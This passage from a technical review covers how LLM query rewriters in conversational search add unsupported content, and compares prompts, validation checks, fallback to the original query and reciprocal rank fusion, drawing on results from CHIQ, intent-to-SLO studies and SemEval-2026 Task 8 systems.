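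Some steps are more likely than others to lead to invented content. The subject check only deletes text. Removing it along with the summary lowered MRR on TopiOCQA from 33.2 to 20.0 but made almost no difference on QReCC, where conversations rarely change subject. The guessed answer adds content from outside the conversation, but it also improved search. Without it, MRR fell from 33.2 to 26.4 on TopiOCQA and from 47.0 to 43.5 on QReCC, so a developer who drops this step to improve faithfulness would probably get somewhat worse search results.

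In one example, a conversation establishes that George Harrison wrote the song "Something" for Pattie Boyd and that Joe Cocker sang it. The user then asks, "Which album is it a part of?" Llama 2 wrote a clumsy query from the original history, describing the song as composed for Boyd but omitting its title. When given the cleaned history, it named the song but also included the answer, *Abbey Road*. The cleaned history also described Boyd as Harrison's wife. Both details are true, but neither was in the original conversation. A check against the cleaned history would accept them, so any check has to use the original conversation.

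Cleaning can also fail without hurting the search. After the assistant listed several hormones, a user asked about the emotional response due to "the third one", which was adrenaline. The restated question was which of the hormones is associated with an emotional response. But the guessed answer happened to mention adrenaline, and the right passage rose from 41st place to fourth. *CHIQ* ran every step at a temperature of 0.7, so a lower setting might prevent some of these errors.

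### Instructions for ChatGPT

*Rewriting Conversational Utterances with Instructed Large Language Models* (Galimzhanova, Muntean and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of prompts, tested five instructions on gpt-3.5-turbo. Each request also contained an example conversation with human rewrites, and the earlier turns of the current conversation with the model's own rewrites. The table shows nDCG@3 after reranking.

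| Instruction | CAsT 2019 | CAsT 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the question, then answer it, using earlier questions and answers | 0.519 | 0.439 |
| Add keywords for a retrieval system | 0.483 | 0.422 |
| Be concise and add no extra sentences or notes | 0.487 | 0.354 |
| Follow a list of eight example rewrites | 0.516 | 0.360 |
| Make the sentence self-explanatory, following the earlier pattern | 0.534 | 0.405 |
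| No rewriting | 0.279 | 0.181 |
| Human rewrites | 0.605 | 0.538 |

The instruction to answer as well as rewrite did best on CAsT 2020, where questions can refer to the assistant's replies. But the prompt used answers that ChatGPT had generated, not the replies in the conversation. A detail taken from the generated answers would be an unsupported addition even though it appeared in the model's input.

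Reusing the model's own rewrites as history is also risky. In one conversation about throat cancer, the user wrote, "Tell me about lung cancer." This needed no rewrite, but the model, using the instruction that did best on CAsT 2019, changed it to "Tell me about throat cancer." The next two rewrites were also about throat cancer instead of lung cancer. When the user later asked what causes throat cancer, the model rewrote the question to ask what causes it "to spread to other areas of the throat". The first mistake probably contributed to the later ones, because it was in the prompt as an example of a correct rewrite.

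The concise instruction was among the weaker ones, but a strict prompt doesn't necessarily hurt search. Athanasiou and colleagues' plainest prompt forbids new terms, allows the assistant's replies only for resolving references, and tells the model to return a complete question unchanged. Recall with this prompt was 52.7%, against 54.1% with their best single prompt, which adapts the query to the vocabulary of the documents. They used DeepSeek-V3.2, which is much larger than the usual small rewriter. They didn't count how often it broke the rules, and a small model may break them more often.

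### Invented requirements in service specifications

*How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* counted invented content in a task somewhat like query rewriting. An operator asks for a service to run on a machine with, say, at least four processor cores. The model reads the request and a snapshot of the available machines, then returns a structured list of requirements. A requirement or value is hallucinated if neither the request nor the snapshot supports it. In one case, an operator asked only for processor use below 40%, and Qwen3.5 9B added that the service must run at the edge of the network. A query rewriter makes the same kind of error when it adds the National Theatre to a question about *Arcadia*.

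The study tested ten models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on 716 requests. It ran each model with and without three worked examples in the prompt, and with and without written reasoning. Examples alone lowered the hallucination rate for eight of the ten. Reasoning lowered it for all ten when the prompt had no examples, and for nine when it had them. With both examples and reasoning, Gemma 4 E4B hallucinated in 0.8% of its responses and Qwen3.5 4B in 1.3%.

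The family of models made a large difference. These are averages over two model sizes and all four prompts.

| Family | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 8.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 19.1% |
| Ministral 3 | 20.3% |
| Granite 4.1 | 27.9% |
| Llama 3 | 61.0% |

The larger model hallucinated less in every family except Qwen3.5. The lowest rates are uncertain because 0.8% of 716 responses is only about six, and a human reviewer disagreed with 7% of the automatic labels in a sample.

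The correct output was an empty list for 195 of the requests, which were ambiguous, contradictory, malformed or unsupported. Without examples or reasoning, the models correctly returned an empty list for between 0% and 80% of these requests, depending on the model. The best configuration did so for 191. When models did respond, they often filled in a missing location or metric. A rewriter faces a similar choice when the conversation doesn't make clear what a reference means.

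This skill weakened when the researchers reworded the requests to resemble messages from busy operators, with background details, reordered conditions or typing errors. The share of bad requests that the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models rejected fell in 15 of 16 configurations, by as much as 18.8 points. A rewriting prompt tested only on tidy questions could similarly do worse on real ones.

### A pipeline with validation

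The requests came from *Intent Engine* (Islam and Calheiros, 2026), which added checks around GPT-4.1 mini. The model first extracts only what the request states, leaving blanks for values such as "the lowest memory use". An ordinary program then rejects the request if it finds an unknown metric, an invalid unit or a contradiction, such as a minimum above the maximum. The system retrieves data about the machines to fill the blanks, then validates the result again.

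| Method | Responses with an unsupported requirement |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 30.5% |
| Instructions and reasoning | 31.8% |
| Instructions and examples | 15.4% |
| Instructions, examples and reasoning | 13.4% |
| Full system | 0.8% |

The full system reduced unsupported requirements by 97% compared with instructions alone. The share of this reduction due to validation is unclear, because the full system also used different prompts and gave the model less data to read. Islam and Calheiros tested the system without retrieval but not without validation. Gemma 4 E4B reached about the same rate on these requests with only a good prompt, although the two studies count errors slightly differently.

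### What carries over to free text

A program can check each field of a specification because the fields are fixed, but it can't check a rewrite this way because an addition can appear in any phrase and there is no list of permitted phrases. The requests also had no earlier turns or pronouns to resolve. The nearest equivalent was looking up a value in the snapshot. With examples and reasoning, the four Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.69 to 0.74 on values they had to look up, compared with 0.92 to 1.00 on stated requirements. Small models prompted to rewrite conversations will probably invent content in more than 1% of cases.

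The benefit of worked examples is more likely to carry over to rewriting, especially when the examples show that the right decision is to add nothing. One example could show a complete question returned unchanged, and another could show a follow-up rewritten with an unclear reference left unresolved. However, the evidence from rewriting is mixed. In *CHIQ*, adding examples made little or no difference to the models' outputs. Reasoning is less promising because it had no consistent effect on hallucination in the trained WeFair rewriters. It also multiplied the energy used per request by 3.5 to 7.1 in the specification study.

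A rewriter could also use the structured format, returning a list of replacements instead of a freely written query. Each replacement would include the words in the conversation that support it. For "it", the model might return "the play *Arcadia*" and quote the user's first question. A program would confirm that the quotation exists and contains the title, then make the replacement. "At the National Theatre" would fail because the model would have nothing to quote. As with other checks on added words, wrong referents taken from the conversation would still pass. Neither specification study tested this design on conversations.

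### Falling back to the original query

The specification study recommends pairing the model with a deterministic, rule-based check. For a rewriter, this check could search the conversation for each added name, and an entailment checker could then test the rewrites that pass. If a rewrite fails, the simplest response is to search with the user's original question. *CHIQ* suggests this kind of fallback for noisy outputs but didn't test one.

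Falling back can do more harm than good because checkers also reject faithful rewrites. The commercial checkers described earlier would flag about 34 of 50 bad rewrites in a set of 1,000, along with 104 good ones. On CAsT 2020, Galimzhanova and colleagues' best rewrites had an nDCG@3 of 0.439, against 0.181 for the original questions. In total nDCG over the 1,000 questions:

loss from replacing good rewrites = 104 × (0.439 − 0.181) ≈ 26.8

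largest possible gain from replacing bad ones = 34 × 0.181 ≈ 6.2

Falling back would make search worse overall even if the bad rewrites had found nothing. The result could be different on MTRAG, where more questions are already complete. Caraman and Silaghi's search score there was 0.422 with rewriting and 0.371 without it. The same calculation gives a loss of 5.3 and a gain of up to 12.6, so falling back would help if the bad rewrites scored below roughly 0.2. These estimates assume that the flagged questions are typical, which they may not be.

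When a question depends on context, a second rewrite is likely to be better than the original question. The software could prompt the rewriter again with a list of the words that have no source, and use the original question only if the new version also fails. If an assistant will act on the query, such as by placing an order, asking the user is safer than either option.

### Searching with more than one query

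Instead of choosing between the original question and the rewrite, a system can search with both and merge the results. WeChat's search does this, and several teams in the MTRAG shared task used more than one query. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *5ting at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, for example, merge the results of two. A common method is reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each document d by its position in every list:

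score(d) = w₁ ÷ (k + rank of d in list 1) + w₂ ÷ (k + rank of d in list 2) + …

The constant k, often 60, limits the advantage of the very top positions, and the weights w set how much each list counts.

Suppose a page about the premiere of *Arcadia* ranks first for the faithful rewrite and 40th for one that wrongly adds the Royal Court. A page about *Rock 'n' Roll*, a Stoppard play that did open at the Royal Court, ranks tenth for the faithful rewrite and first for the other. With both rewrites weighted at 1, the *Arcadia* page scores 0.026 and the *Rock 'n' Roll* page 0.031, so the error puts the wrong page first. With weights of 0.9 for the faithful rewrite and 0.1 for the other, the *Arcadia* page comes first, scoring 0.0158 against 0.0145.

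Some entries in the shared task used one query and others used several. In *JCT at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, Farhan and Liebeskind (2026) used a rewriter with only 1.5 billion parameters and ran dense and word-based searches in parallel.

| System | Rewriter | Search | Official nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athanasiou and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Five rewrites, one retriever | 0.578 (1st of 38) |
| *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* | No task-specific training, "controlled" rewriting | Dense and word-based | 0.545 (3rd) |
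| Caraman and Silaghi | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B | Dense and word-based | 0.531 (8th) |
| Farhan and Liebeskind | Qwen 1.5B | Dense and word-based | 0.174 |

All four systems also reranked their results. The size of the rewriter probably explains only a small part of the gap between the last two. Even without rewriting, Caraman and Silaghi's system scored 0.371 on their development questions, while Farhan and Liebeskind's, with rewriting, scored 0.199 on theirs. The difference must come mostly from retrieval and reranking.

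The official scores also exclude underspecified questions, which don't contain enough information to identify what the user means. A system that guesses a title for every one of these questions is therefore not ranked lower for it. Farhan and Liebeskind used these questions to show weaknesses of generative rewriting.

### Why fusion helped one team and hurt another

Athanasiou and colleagues rewrite each question in five ways. One rewrite only resolves references, and another uses the vocabulary of the documents. The others add a made-up answer, expand the question through reasoning, or append names and keywords. On the development questions, recall in the first five results was 48.3% without rewriting, 54.1% with the best single rewrite and 59.1% with all five. It rose to 60.7% when they first merged the results from the three less reliable rewrites into one list and gave that list a weight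 of only 5 to 15%. This helped most on the finance forums, where they say those rewrites were most likely to contain hallucinations, though they give no count.

Caraman and Silaghi, by contrast, got worse search results from three versions of each query than from a single rewrite. Athanasiou and colleagues' rewrites helped even before they reduced the weight of the unreliable ones, so weighting can't fully explain the difference. They used a much larger model with a separate prompt for each purpose, whereas Caraman and Silaghi had trained theirs to write one concise query, so its variants may have been either near-copies or mistakes.

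Athanasiou and colleagues also used a stronger retriever, ELSER, which scored 0.444 on the raw questions, compared with 0.251 for a dense retriever from the family that Caraman and Silaghi used and 0.130 for BM25. MTRAG's annotators had mostly reviewed passages found by ELSER, which gives it an advantage. With weaker retrievers, each extra query brings in more irrelevant passages. Neither team tested these explanations separately.

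Other results suggest that fusion works when the lists are of similar quality but contain different relevant passages. *CHIQ* merged results from its prompted model with those from a small fine-tuned rewriter. On TopiOCQA with BM25, the two had MRRs of 22.5 and 17.0 separately and 25.6 together. With Mistral on CAsT 2021, the gap was much wider (67.0 and 44.4), and the merged list scored 66.1, slightly below the better list alone. When Athanasiou and colleagues added three more retrievers to their finished system, recall in the first 100 results rose from 90.1% to 92.6%, but recall in the first five fell from 60.7% to 56.9%.

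Extra rewrites may also be unnecessary. With a reranker, Athanasiou and colleagues' plainest rewrite alone reached 59.4%, 1.3 points below the full system. Using one strict rewrite and a good reranker would take much less computation and give a small model fewer chances to invent something.

Fusion doesn't make any of the queries more faithful. If one model writes every version, it may add the same theatre from memory to several of them, and the fusion formula will count the repetition as agreement.
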